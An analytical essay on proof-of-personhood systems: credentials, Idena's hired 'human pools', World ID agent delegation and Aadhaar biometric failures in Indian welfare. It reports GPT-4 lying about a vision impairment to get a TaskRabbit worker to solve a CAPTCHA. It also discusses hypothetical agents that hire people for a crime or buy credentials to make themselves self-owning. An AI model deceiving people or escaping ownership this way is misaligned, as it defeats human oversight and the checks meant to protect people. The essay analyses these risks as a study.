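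Choudhuri and colleagues aim to show that someone is "a real, unique, and reputable human". Reputation is useful to a software project that has to decide whose code to accept. But it would be dangerous for a human-priority AI to require it, because people with bad reputations and people nobody knows are human too. Asimov's Georges made a similar mistake when they turned the qualities of a good human into a test for being human.

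### When services demand a credential

Adler and colleagues discuss four areas of risk and call their treatment preliminary. On access, they worry about older people who find the technology difficult and about groups that cannot get a credential. They recommend that everyone keep some way to reach vital services, and that issuers test fallback procedures for people whose citizenship or residence changes. They also expect less exclusion if services require credentials only for optional extras.

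The second area is free expression. People may keep quiet because they believe that others can trace their credential, even if nobody can. Readers may discount anyone who hasn't verified, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. The cryptography can't prevent this last harm, because it only hides the identity of people who have a credential.

The third is the power of issuers and large services. Adler and colleagues want issuers to store as little information as possible, submit to audits and democratic oversight, and perhaps publish their software. The fourth is attack and error, which includes websites that trick people into uploading identity papers by pretending to renew a credential. A standard renewal procedure would make these fake requests easier to recognise. Most of these remedies depend on issuers behaving well or on somebody who can make them do so.

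Some services already require people to prove their identity or age. According to World Bank figures, about 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, which cuts them off from phone calls and mobile money. Some refugee camps require an iris scan for food and cash. Woodruff, Balfanz and colleagues report in *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* that supporters value the scans because they guard against people registering twice, while refugee advocates object to a permanent database of vulnerable people. Porcelli reports that in US states that require websites to check ages, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that do so and often asks users for face photographs, government IDs and the name of the site they want to visit.

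Even a voluntary credential can become hard to do without. Adler and colleagues cite a result from economics that if trustworthy parties have a strong incentive to disclose something, others come to treat silence as a bad sign. They welcome this effect for AI agents, because an agent that could not show a human backer would look suspicious. But the same reasoning applies to people. A human-priority AI would be right to take a missing credential as some evidence against a stranger where almost everyone could easily get one, but wrong to do so in a district where few people have identity papers.

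### What is in use in late 2026

Porcelli calls personhood credentials "a concept and a framework without a deployment". That is fair if it means the full design, in which a range of issuers each give a person only one credential and the person's pseudonyms can't be linked. Some systems have parts of this design.

Adler and colleagues cited British Columbia's Person credential as a particularly relevant example. According to the Government of British Columbia's undated page *Get your Person credential*, each person can have only one, and only select pilot projects accept it. Applicants must be at least 19 and have a provincial services card and a smartphone or tablet. A 17-year-old therefore can't get one, so an AI that asked for it would be testing for adulthood as well as humanness.

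The credential is also closer to a digital identity card than to a bare proof of personhood. The Government of British Columbia designed it to prove a holder's identity and carry their name, date of birth, photograph and address. The province says in *Person credential* that it doesn't know when, where or how people use the credential, except when they access government services. That limits what the issuer learns, but two websites that both receive a holder's name can still use it to match their records.

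Vouching credentials are at an earlier stage. LF Decentralized Trust's *The First Person Linux Kernel Maintainer Verification Project* (2026) describes plans to replace the web of trust used by developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) announces a talk on the subject to the kernel's developers, scheduled for 7 October. It cites as a reason for concern the compromise of XZ Utils, a software package in which a contributor had inserted a back door. Proof of personhood alone would not stop a human from doing the same.

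The largest project is the European Union's digital identity wallet. Every member state must provide at least one by December 2026, free to individuals. The wallet holds a set of identity data that must be unique within the member state, so a citizen of two states might have two sets. According to a European Commission discussion paper that Porcelli quotes, proof of having this data would be enough to indicate that a user is human, provided that a limit prevents people from reusing it.

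The wallets don't yet fully meet either of Adler and colleagues' requirements. If a holder presents the identity data in the ordinary way, websites can recognise it from one visit to the next. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this, but the EU's reference app doesn't switch them on, although one scheme can produce them in under a second on a phone. From 24 December 2026, a website must also register before requesting anything from a wallet.

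Porcelli proposes to get around registration by adding one registered issuer between the wallets and the websites. The issuer would check that someone has valid identity data and then sign a fixed number of tokens without seeing them, like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The holder spends a token at each website. The website can verify the issuer's signature, but it can't match the token to a person, even with the issuer's help. The state can still stop someone from getting new tokens by cancelling their identity data, but the tokens they already have work until the end of the period.

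The limit on tokens depends on a feature that no released wallet has. Wallets must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each website or issuer, but the current design also lets users hold several pseudonyms with the same website or issuer, delete them and replace them. If Ana lived in the EU, she could get a second allowance of tokens by deleting her pseudonym and applying again. The issuer could catch her by recognising her identity data instead, but that is the kind of tracking the scheme is meant to avoid.

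## Verified humans whose credentials others use

A service that relies on a test of personhood can be misled even when the test gives the correct result, because another person may be using that result. Suppose a man solves a set of puzzles, is correctly verified as a human whom the system has not counted before, and gives the account to whoever paid him. The payer now controls the account's votes and decides who gets its money.

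This happened on a large scale at Idena, a blockchain that started in August 2019 and was meant to give every human one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (2024), by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, describes its first three years. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens. The paper's account of Idena's failure is more credible because it hurts their own project, but its reports of success call for caution.

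### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena tested all its participants at once, every one to three weeks, at an hour announced in advance. They logged on from around the world and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of pictures that told a story in one order but not in another. Participants made the puzzles themselves from random pairs of words, and afterwards they had to agree on the right answers. An account reached full "human" status after its fourth session.

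The puzzles were meant to keep out bots, and the shared start time was meant to keep anyone from being counted twice, as the closed doors did at Borge and colleagues' party. The start time was a weaker safeguard, because a quick person can solve two sets of puzzles but can't attend two parties at once. Ohlhaver and colleagues believe, from anecdotes alone, that a few people managed two accounts and hardly anyone managed three.

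Idena paid participants in its own tokens, partly for passing the sessions and partly for running a node, a computer that helps keep the ledger. Between January 2020 and May 2022, the median reward was $14 per account per round, with a range of $1.60 to $98.

The designers also anticipated that people might sell their accounts. Whoever knows an account's private key, a long secret number, controls the account. Idena locked up a fifth of every reward, and the owner could withdraw this money only by destroying the account. A buyer therefore risked the seller keeping a copy of the key and using it to destroy the account and take the money. The buyer also needed somebody to solve the puzzles at the next session. Under these rules, it made more sense to hire people than to buy their accounts.

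### Human pools

As the Idena network grew, groups of accounts began to send their rewards to a single address at the same moment. The money then went to exchanges and never came back. Modified copies of Idena's software also appeared, which let people do the puzzles without seeing the account's key. In December 2020 an operator in Russia told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to do the puzzles or find others to do them.

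Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate typical hourly wages at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large operator worked. A session took about 15 minutes, including setup. At those rates a worker cost 55 cents in Russia or 18 cents in Indonesia, and even the worst round paid the operator $1.60. The paper puts an operator's margin at 2 to 55 times the worker's wage, but the 55 appears to be dollars per hour, and the same figures give a ratio of about 77. Both ratios assume that people accepted the going rate for 15 minutes' work, which the paper doesn't show.

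Some workers never knew their account had a key, and others had seen the key but didn't understand that it controlled money and a vote. An operator in Egypt posted a video of children taking part, and Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether the children had been paid or thought it was a game.

The operators said in their defence that running a node without interruption, keeping a stable connection and changing tokens into roubles were a nuisance, and that they did these chores for people who had agreed to it. Some pools may well have worked like that. A family that lets its most technical member hold the keys produces the same pattern of payments on the ledger as a boss who uses 500 employees' credentials without their knowledge.

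Idena tried to alert the workers by adding watermarks to the puzzles, but few reacted. In March 2021 it instead began allowing accounts to join pools openly. A pool's operator could then run one node for all its members without needing their keys. In exchange, each pool had only one vote, however many accounts it contained.

This made pools visible, but it also made them cheaper. Suppose each account earns c from the puzzle sessions and m from its node, while the time for the puzzles costs t and the node costs n. A pool of a accounts used to make a profit of

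a(c + m − t − n),

and under the new rule it made

a(c + m − t) − n.

The difference is (a − 1)n. A pool of 1,000 accounts saved the cost of 999 nodes, while someone with a single account saved nothing. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. The table shows the position in May 2022, with small pools' rewards and votes calculated as the remainder.

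| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single accounts | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Pools of fewer than 15 accounts | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, and in all of them found signs that the operator still held the members' keys. For example, accounts joined or closed within moments of each other, and some sent the operator money they had earned before joining. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 separate entities. These 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

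The 23 operators made up less than 0.6% of the network's distinct entities. Each pool counts as one entity, so this is a share of independent participants, not of accounts.

The evidence is strong that outsiders controlled these accounts, but weaker on whether the workers were deceived. Two operators, who together had about 14% of the network's accounts, confirmed that they paid people. For the others, Ohlhaver and colleagues rely largely on the fact that nobody advertised a service for looking after keys and nobody complained about a bad one. But a worker who felt cheated might have complained to the person who hired him rather than on a blockchain forum. Nobody knows who ran one of the three largest groups, so the claim that humans solved its puzzles rests on the belief that no bot could. The 40% figure may also be too low, because the study left out 84 medium-sized pools with 21.5% of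 the accounts.

The rule of one vote per pool probably saved the network. People with single accounts had most of the votes, and they used them to change how Idena paid rewards. But the rule worked only because pool operators cared more about money than power. None of them split their pools into single accounts again, although they could have recovered the votes that way after three rounds.

The same rule would give a human-priority AI a poor picture of what Idena's humans wanted. If the AI counted votes, the people behind 61% of the accounts would have almost no influence, and if it counted accounts, the operators would choose on their behalf. Either way, the AI would learn nothing about the wishes of a worker in Indonesia who had never heard of the vote.

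### Humans who act like bots

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish two kinds of resistance to Sybil attacks. A system has *de jure* resistance if it filters out bots, so that a human stands behind each account. It has *de facto* resistance if it also filters out humans who act like programmable bots because someone else controls them. They argue that Idena achieved *de jure* but not *de facto* resistance.

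This diagnosis is good, but it would be dangerous as an instruction to an AI that protects humans. A worker is still human after an operator takes his key. If the AI filtered out people like him, it would stop protecting people who were already being exploited, including the children in the video. The worker has a full claim under the rule "do not harm humans", and he is also owed his share under the rule "give every human one equal share", but the operator receives it. One Indonesian operator built up more than 1,400 accounts. By the end of the period, an account brought in $2 to $14 per round, so a pool of that size took in between $2,800 and $19,600 per round.

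The AI therefore needs to ask who controls an account as well as whether a human passed the test for it. *Compressed to 0* makes this harder than necessary by treating control as a matter of degree that covers all social influence, so that anyone whose friends shape her opinions is partly a puppet. That view is surely partly right, but a woman whose brother persuades her to vote for Bob can still change her mind in the booth, whereas a worker who has never seen his key can't change how his account votes.

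Cryptographers have worked on a defence against one way of selling control of a key. Alice could lock her key inside tamper-proof hardware that will only sign a vote for Bob, then sell Bob that guarantee. A "proof of complete knowledge" prevents this by showing that whoever holds the key can use it freely. It would not have helped Idena's workers, because the operators had free use of the keys and could have produced the proof themselves.

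Ohlhaver and colleagues oppose hunting down pools, because only total surveillance could separate exploitation from cooperation. They would rather replace the single global register with many overlapping groups, and give more weight to proposals that win support from people who usually disagree. That might weaken operators, whose accounts all vote alike. But it raises a new difficulty for an AI that is supposed to count humans equally, because somebody has to decide which humans are too similar to count in full.

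### Does Idena generalise?

*Compressed to 0* presents the case as a warning to every system that combines proof of personhood with money or votes. One small network, which never had more than 15,778 accounts, can't show that all such systems are at risk. But the mechanism needs only three conditions, which can be checked in other systems. The account has to produce something its operator can collect, that reward has to exceed what some people will accept for passing the test, and the operator has to be able to use the account after the person who passed the test has left.

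World ID meets the condition about money, since World gives tokens to people who enrol. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press coverage from May 2023 of sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offering verified World accounts with credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that a World ID cost $30 at one point. These are second-hand reports of social media posts, so they show that people offered accounts for sale, but not how many were sold or how many worked.

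The Orb makes it harder to recruit people in bulk, because each person has to visit a device. But World ID is easier to exploit than Idena in one respect, because a buyer may need the seller only once. An Idena operator needed the same worker, or a replacement, every few weeks, and each session gave the worker a chance to ask questions or demand more money. World's later selfie checks would weaken the buyer's position if services use them and the buyer can't get around them.

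World's plan to replace lost credentials at an Orb would discourage sales in the same way as Idena's locked money, because the seller could take the credential back after the buyer had paid. Ohlhaver and colleagues predict that when sales become difficult, operators will start hiring people long term, as they did at Idena. The prediction is reasonable, though Idena is the only case that supports it.

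Other credentials are less likely to follow the pattern. An Idena account was worth nothing to a worker who didn't know what it was, so he lost nothing by giving it away. A European who rented out the digital wallet with her legal identity would risk debts and contracts in her own name, so unlike Idena's workers, she has a reason to refuse $14. The accounts most at risk are probably those that show only that the holder is a unique human, because their holders have little to lose by giving them up. Unfortunately, the same lack of personal information also protects people's privacy.

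### AI agents that hire people

An AI can also use a human's pass. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an exercise in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The lie was plausible because CAPTCHAs do shut out people who can't see them. Researchers guided the model through parts of the exercise, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have arranged alone.

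The CAPTCHA itself worked as designed, since a human did solve it. Harder puzzles would not have made any difference.

Hiring has since become simpler through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, where people offer their time to AI agents that need someone with a body. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Joshua Krook's analysis of a hypothetical agent that plans a crime and hires people through labour platforms for the separate steps. Each worker knows too little to be guilty, and the agent, as an artificial entity, can't have criminal intent in law, so nobody meets the legal conditions for responsibility.

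If one of these workers brought a request to a human-priority AI, the AI should treat him as a human and protect him from harm. But because the request isn't his, the AI has no reason to give it the weight of a human wish, and he may not know whose wish it is.

World responds to human farms, operations like the Idena pools, by checking uniqueness. In a white paper quoted in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, World argues that without proof of personhood, influence concentrates among those who use bots, coordinated networks or "purchased accounts". It proposes making participation "human-bounded", so that the number of participants can't exceed the number of people.

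The argument is right about numbers. One hired worker can pass a test that checks only humanness for a thousand different agents, but if the test also checks uniqueness, a thousand accounts require a thousand people. At the alleged price of $30 each, a thousand credentials would cost $30,000, while a thousand CAPTCHAs would cost about $40 at the solver's price given earlier. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a buyer can use a credential more than once, but the higher price would still put off many spammers.

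It would not deter everyone, because one operator can still control many accounts by using other people's credentials, as the Russian operator did with 500 people. A uniqueness check gives no protection against an impostor who needs only one identity, since a single hired person would pass it. An AI faces this problem when it has to decide whether a single stranger is human.

### Agents with a human behind them

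In the cases so far, the human's role has been hidden from the service. People can also delegate openly, and there are good reasons to allow it. A woman who sends an AI agent to book a train ticket is not deceiving anyone, but a website that blocks all bots will block her agent too.

In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, software tools that let people delegate their World ID to an AI agent. World calls the result a "human-backed agent". According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, such an agent can show that one real person is behind it without revealing who that person is. AgentKit works with x402, a protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare that agents use to make payments.

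World's example of the problem is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, World said a few people had used large numbers of agents there to promote particular crypto tokens and distort the site's figures. A small fee per agent would slow this down, but a rich person can pay many fees, so World says "the missing piece is uniqueness".

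One trial showed that the limit can work. World offered 500 hats, one per verified human, and let agents buy them. The agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500 and that extra agents did not entitle anyone to extra hats. It was an easy test, though, because hardly anyone would recruit strangers to get more hats.

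The documentation of Browserbase, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents, shows what a service actually checks. The person first passes the Orb's scan and then registers a wallet address, once, in a public list called AgentBook. Her agent signs a short message with the wallet's key whenever it wants a browser session. Browserbase's software then goes through four steps:

1. It decodes the message.
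2. It checks the message's fields and that the message has not expired.
3. It works out from the signature which wallet address signed.
4. It looks up whether that address belongs to a registered human in AgentBook.

The agent gets a verified browser if every step succeeds, and otherwise an ordinary browser with no error message. The software checks only at the start, and a verified session stays verified until it ends. Websites the agent visits can identify the browser as a verified Browserbase browser, but they receive no information about the wallet or the World ID.

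A successful check therefore shows that an Orb-verified human once registered this address, and that something with access to the key recently signed a message. A service can reasonably infer from this that a unique human authorised the agent at some point. It can't infer that she chose the specific action, or even that she knows about the session. She may have told the agent to find a cheap hotel, and the agent may have decided on its own to bid against a hundred other travellers.

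The check would not detect a human pool either. An operator could pay someone to enrol and to register a wallet whose key the operator holds. The operator's agent would then look the same in the four steps as one that the registered person runs herself.

These gaps matter more when agents handle money. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that manages a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, reports that payment networks and banks are already building systems that let agents find services, negotiate and pay with growing autonomy. In October 2026, World included AgentKit in its products for banks. The Block reports that a customer can give an agent what World calls "Proofs" about herself, which the agent then presents to another company.

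A bank needs to know more about a customer than that she is a unique human. US law requires issuers of stablecoins, crypto tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, to identify their account holders. In a comment to regulators, World Foundation asked that the final rule explicitly accept zero-knowledge proofs as part of these customer checks. Such proofs could confirm particular facts about a customer, but not whether she wanted to make a given payment. If an agent misread an email and emptied her account, the proof that she is human would still be valid.

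Other designs are meant to record what the human allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes one that extends the widely used standards for logging in to one website with an account from another. The user signs a token that names the agent and limits what it may do, and a service can check the token before acting. The framework also translates plain-language instructions into rules that software can enforce and people can audit.

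Companies make similar promises. Biometric Update's *Incode, Prove unveil identity layers to secure AI agent transactions* describes a product from Prove that ties a person's identity, intent, payment details and consent to each transaction. A product from its competitor Incode links an agent to its owner's biometrics, lists what the agent may do and monitors it for unusual behaviour. These descriptions come from the sellers, but the aim is right, because a permission with limits is much better evidence of what someone wants than mere proof that they are human.

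No list of permissions can settle every case. "Book me a hotel under $200", for example, permits a room beside a motorway, which the person may not want. A service could ask the person to approve each act, but people use agents to avoid doing that, and those who get fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading. Approval also fails against hired humans, because a worker who solves puzzles for 55 cents will presumably tap "yes" for a few cents more.

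A human-priority AI could check more carefully when more is at stake. For a train ticket, a human-backed agent with a suitable permission is enough. Before helping an agent sell someone's house, the AI should reach the owner through a channel the agent does not control.

### Agents whose owners have died

The human behind an agent may also be dead. None of Browserbase's four steps involves checking whether the registered person is still alive, so an agent with money in its wallet could keep presenting her proof after she dies.

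Hu and Fangting explore this possibility through speculative design, which uses invented objects to think about future problems. They start from agents that run on blockchains. Such an agent can hold its own wallet and pay for its own computing, and special hardware can seal its keys so that even the person who launched it can't extract them. On Spore.fun, a real example that started in 2024, agents issue tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. An agent like this keeps trading if its owner dies. It stops when it runs out of money, but anyone who tops up its wallet, even decades later, can start it again.

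They call an agent without an owner "feral", like a domestic animal that has gone wild. Nobody corrects it any more, but the market still selects for behaviour that keeps it solvent. Over time, its behaviour may have little to do with what its former owner wanted.

Their remedy is a fictional technical standard, dated February 2035, that requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a register of deaths records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

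Hu and Fangting then attack their own proposal, with language models helping to play both sides. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living woman dead, then take over her agents. Someone who benefits from a dead man's agents could keep his death off the register. An automatic transfer at death could reward murder. More witnesses, delays and a chance for the supposedly dead person to object would make these attacks harder.

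The last attack is on the proof of humanity. An agent buys personhood credentials on a grey market, pays people to pass the biometric checks, and names the resulting "human" as heir. When the agent's owner dies, ownership passes to this false human, so the agent in effect owns itself. The paperwork is in order, but nobody can meet the new owner. Hu and Fangting argue that stronger checks can't end such attacks, because each right that verified humans gain makes a false identity more valuable.

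This scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has reported an agent doing it, but each step resembles something that has happened. Idena's operators hired people to pass a test, sellers have advertised World IDs, and GPT-4 got a stranger to solve a CAPTCHA. It is less clear that an agent could do all of this unnoticed or would have any motive to.

### What a human-priority AI owes an agent

Hu and Fangting leave open whether an agent should have any say in who inherits it. A human-priority AI would face a similar question whenever an agent presented proof of a human backer.

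Proof that a person is behind an agent gives an AI a reason to take the agent's requests seriously, because mistreating the agent can harm that person. If the AI cheats a woman's agent out of a fair price, she loses money. If it deletes the agent for no reason, she loses something useful. The AI should avoid both for her sake. None of this gives the agent a claim of its own, and having ten agents gives her no larger claim than having one.

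An AI sometimes owes an agent less than it owes the person the agent acts for. Suppose an agent asks the AI to move its owner's savings into a token that is about to collapse. A valid proof shows that the owner once authorised the agent, but the AI's duty is to her, and she would probably want it to refuse or at least ask her first. An AI that treated the agent as if it were its owner would harm her while trying to put a human first.

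When an agent's owner dies, the claims it carried for her pass to other people or lapse. Her heirs have an interest in the money in its wallet, and her instructions may deserve respect for a while, as a will does. An agent with no owner, no heir and nobody who depends on it has no claim under a rule that puts humans first, even if its proof still passes every check. It might have a separate claim if it could suffer, but holding a credential that once belonged to a human would not be evidence that it can.

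## Aadhaar and death registers: what happens to people a test rejects

Idena's workers lost rewards that many of them did not know they had earned. In larger systems, people must already pass a machine-read identity check to collect food, a pension or a maternity payment, and those who are rejected notice at once.

The largest of these systems is Aadhaar, which the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs. About 1.34 billion people hold a live Aadhaar number, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). To enrol, a resident gives a name, date of birth, sex and address, and an operator records ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph of the face. Like World ID, Aadhaar establishes uniqueness by comparing these biometrics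 with those of everyone already enrolled. If the software finds no match, UIDAI issues a 12-digit number.

Everyday use involves a simpler comparison. A poor household's ration card entitles it to grain from a licensed dealer, typically five kilos of rice or wheat a month per person. Officials link the card to the Aadhaar numbers of the people on it. At the shop, a member of the household puts a finger on the dealer's machine, or looks into an iris scanner if there is one. The machine sends the reading to the central database, which compares it with that one person's record and returns yes or no. The machine checks only whether the customer is the person on the card, and nobody in the shop doubts that she is human.

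### A randomised test in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began introducing fingerprint checks at its ration shops in 2016. The state government let three economists randomise the order in which areas received the machines, so that they could compare similar places with and without the check. The experiment covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The machines went to 87 sub-districts first, and the other 45 served as a control group. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports the results.

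The economists estimated leakage, the grain that disappears between the government's warehouse and the household. They surveyed some 3,800 households and subtracted what people said they had received from what the government had sent out.

On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage. The average household received about the same benefits as before and had slightly more trouble collecting them. But benefits fell in value by about 10% for the nearly one quarter of households that had not linked their card to an Aadhaar number when the study began.

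The check probably failed to reduce leakage because dealers mostly cheated on quantity. A dealer can scan a customer's finger, record a full ration and hand over only part of it, which even a perfect fingerprint reader would not detect. Biometric Update's *Corruption, costs and cut-offs* gives examples from two villages in Jharkhand. In one, a civil society group studied 40 ration cards and found that the holders had received 57% of their grain while the dealer recorded the full amount. In the other, holders of 100 cards received about a third. Both are small samples collected by campaigners.

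In 2017 the state began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain each dealer should get. If it had sent a dealer 100 sacks and his machine had recorded sales of 80, officials assumed that he still had 20 and sent only 80 the next month. A dealer who had sold those 20 sacks on the black market now had too little for his customers. So did a dealer who had given grain to people whose fingerprints failed and had not recorded it in the machine.

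Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food households received. Most of the government's savings came from reduced leakage, but very roughly a fifth to a third came out of people's rations. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. They attribute the harm mainly to how officials managed the transition, not to biometric checks as such. That is plausible for the supply cuts, since officials could have written off the old balances, but less convincing for households that lost out before the cuts began.

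In a rejoinder published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and others objected that summaries of the results gave the impression that the study had produced experimental evidence of biometrics reducing leakage, "when it does nothing of the sort". They are right about the randomised part of the study. The evidence for the later fall in leakage is a comparison over time, because the supply cuts applied to the control areas too. Still, a sudden drop that coincides with the cuts is hard to explain any other way.

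### What the government counts as success

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology defends Aadhaar by saying that more than 3,100 benefit schemes use it and that it has made delivery "leak-proof" by removing duplicate and ineligible recipients. The ministry adds that the Aadhaar Act of 2016 forbids anyone to deny an eligible person a benefit because authentication failed.

A parliamentary committee said that removing 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 had improved targeting, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). But a count of cancelled cards does not show how many belonged to people who were dead, invented or too rich to qualify. Biometric Update reports that hundreds of thousands of families in Jharkhand lost their rations after officials cancelled cards that were not linked to Aadhaar. It also mentions reports from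 several states of people starving to death.

There is good evidence that the lists need cleaning. Sambad's *କାର, କୋଠା ସବୁ ଅଛି, ତଥାପି ନେଉଛନ୍ତି ମାଗଣା ଚାଉଳ* (2026) describes an official survey of 51,303 households, which found that 13.2% of the people receiving free grain were ineligible. Some of their households owned a car or an air conditioner, or included a government employee. This is a much stronger argument for checking incomes than for checking fingerprints, because people who are too well off to qualify would usually pass a fingerprint test.

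Officials can easily confuse the two kinds of problem. In January 2026 the central government sent the state of Bihar a list of 5.2 million "doubtful" recipients, which mixed car owners and taxpayers with people whose Aadhaar details had discrepancies. *Centre Points Out 52 Lakh 'Doubtful' PDS Beneficiaries In Bihar* (Raj, 2026) reports that the state told the officers of its 101 subdivisions to verify every name by the end of the month. That is an average of more than 51,000 names per subdivision.

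### How often the check fails

Nobody has published a good current figure for how often Aadhaar authentication fails. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018) gave match rates of 93.8% for 2013 and 95.0% for 2014. Also in 2018, UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that 12% of authentications for government services failed, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. The 12% excludes people who failed at first but succeeded later the same day.

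An independent count gives a much lower failure rate. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* covers the first half of December 2017, when 94,030 of 3.77 million ration cards, or 2.5%, failed. Part of the gap may come from how failure is defined. A household of four has up to 40 fingers to try, so its card can succeed even if the grandmother who came to the shop never passes.

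A more recent estimate is less useful. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* puts the failure rate at 6.5%, or 20.3 million failures out of 312 million biometric checks a month. It cites no source, and elsewhere it gives a total of 96 million checks a day, which would be about nine times as many a month.

The government could settle the matter, since UIDAI had processed nearly 178 billion authentications of all kinds by May 2026, according to UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026). But in an earlier answer to parliament, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology said UIDAI kept no record of failures by state, month or scheme, and that the law did not require one. India's national auditor, CAG, found UIDAI had no system for analysing what caused the errors. In August 2025 a member of parliament asked whether anyone had surveyed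 how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits this way. The ministry's reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), lists ways to authenticate but mentions no survey. Another committee has since recommended that the expansion of direct benefits be "aligned with authentication reliability", according to ThePrint, which would require measuring that reliability.

The same reply does identify old people and manual labourers as those who tend to fail, because age and manual work wear down fingerprints. They are also more likely than office workers to need free grain. The Wire quotes a ration dealer in Jharkhand who said that elderly villagers walk miles through the forest to his shop. He rubs sanitiser on their fingers and tries each one, but some still go home with nothing. As with CAPTCHAs, the same people may fail nearly every time, but here they go without food when they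 do.

A failed match is also poor evidence of fraud. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is an impostor, and the machine catches every impostor but wrongly rejects 5% of honest customers. Out of 1,000 customers, it then rejects one impostor and about 50 honest people. The ministry argued in 2018 that a "no" from the database is not a failed authentication, presumably because "no" is the correct result when the fingerprint belongs to someone else. The software is right to reject impostors, but on these assumptions 98% of the people it rejects would be honest.

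### Faces instead of fingers

UIDAI now promotes face authentication as the remedy for worn fingerprints. It had carried out two billion face checks by 10 August 2025, the second billion within six months, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Sets New Benchmark* (2025). This should help many labourers whose work has worn down their fingerprints, although faces change too.

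Since July 2025, India's main nutrition programme for mothers and small children, which serves 47.3 million people, has required a face scan before it hands out food. BOOM's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* describes a health worker asking a woman to take off her headscarf, wipe her forehead and stand nearer the light. They get a match after ten minutes. Other women never match, because pregnancy, illness or age has changed their faces since the photograph on their record was taken. The ministry in charge has not disclosed whether anyone tested the system on pregnant women, or how much fraud it has prevented.

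BOOM also reports that nearly half of those eligible had not received rations through the system by the end of 2025. Failed matches can't explain all of that, because cheap phones, slow scans and trouble receiving text-message codes had already caused problems in a pilot.

A better figure comes from a separate cash benefit for mothers. In August 2026 the government told parliament that 529,554 applicants across India had run into failed biometric or face authentication, according to The New Indian Express' *Gujarat* (2026). Another 613,633 were waiting because the payment system had no link between their bank account and Aadhaar. A woman drops off the list once her check succeeds, so the figures count the people stuck at one moment and don't show how long they had waited. The payment is meant for pregnancy and the months after a birth, and a delay can last beyond that period.

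### Living people on the register of the dead

A ration machine rejects people one visit at a time, but a false entry in a death register can cut someone off from banks, courts and welfare offices all at once, because they all rely on the register and none of them checks again.

In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, relatives have stolen land by getting an official to record its owner as dead, so that it passes to the heirs. According to Open's *The Living Dead*, this isn't hard to arrange, and the victim has usually been away from the village. Lal Bihari left his village as a small child, after his father died, and became a sari weaver in another town. Capital FM (2015) reports that in the 1970s he discovered that his three-acre plot belonged to a cousin, who had conspired with a corrupt local official to have him declared dead.

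It took Lal Bihari 17 years to become officially alive again. DW reports that he sold his small factory to pay for lawyers and other expenses, and that some officials advised him to give up. He added "Mritak" (deceased) to his name and founded an association of dead people in 1980. He also kidnapped his cousin, stood for election against two prime ministers and demanded a widow's pension for his wife. All this makes sense as an attempt to get some branch of the state to record that he was alive. The police could not easily charge him with kidnapping while he was listed as dead, and if the pension office turned down his wife, it would have to explain why she was not a widow.

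According to Motherland, replies to his requests for official information show that the state has recognised more than 500 such people as living. His association estimates that there may be tens of thousands across India. Outlook India's *In UP's Azamgarh, 'Living Dead' Have A Long Legal Battle To Fight* describes a man who learned that he was recorded as dead only in 2015, when two people tried to sell his half-acre of land. Another victim, aged 75, told Open that his own son had arranged for him to be recorded as dead.

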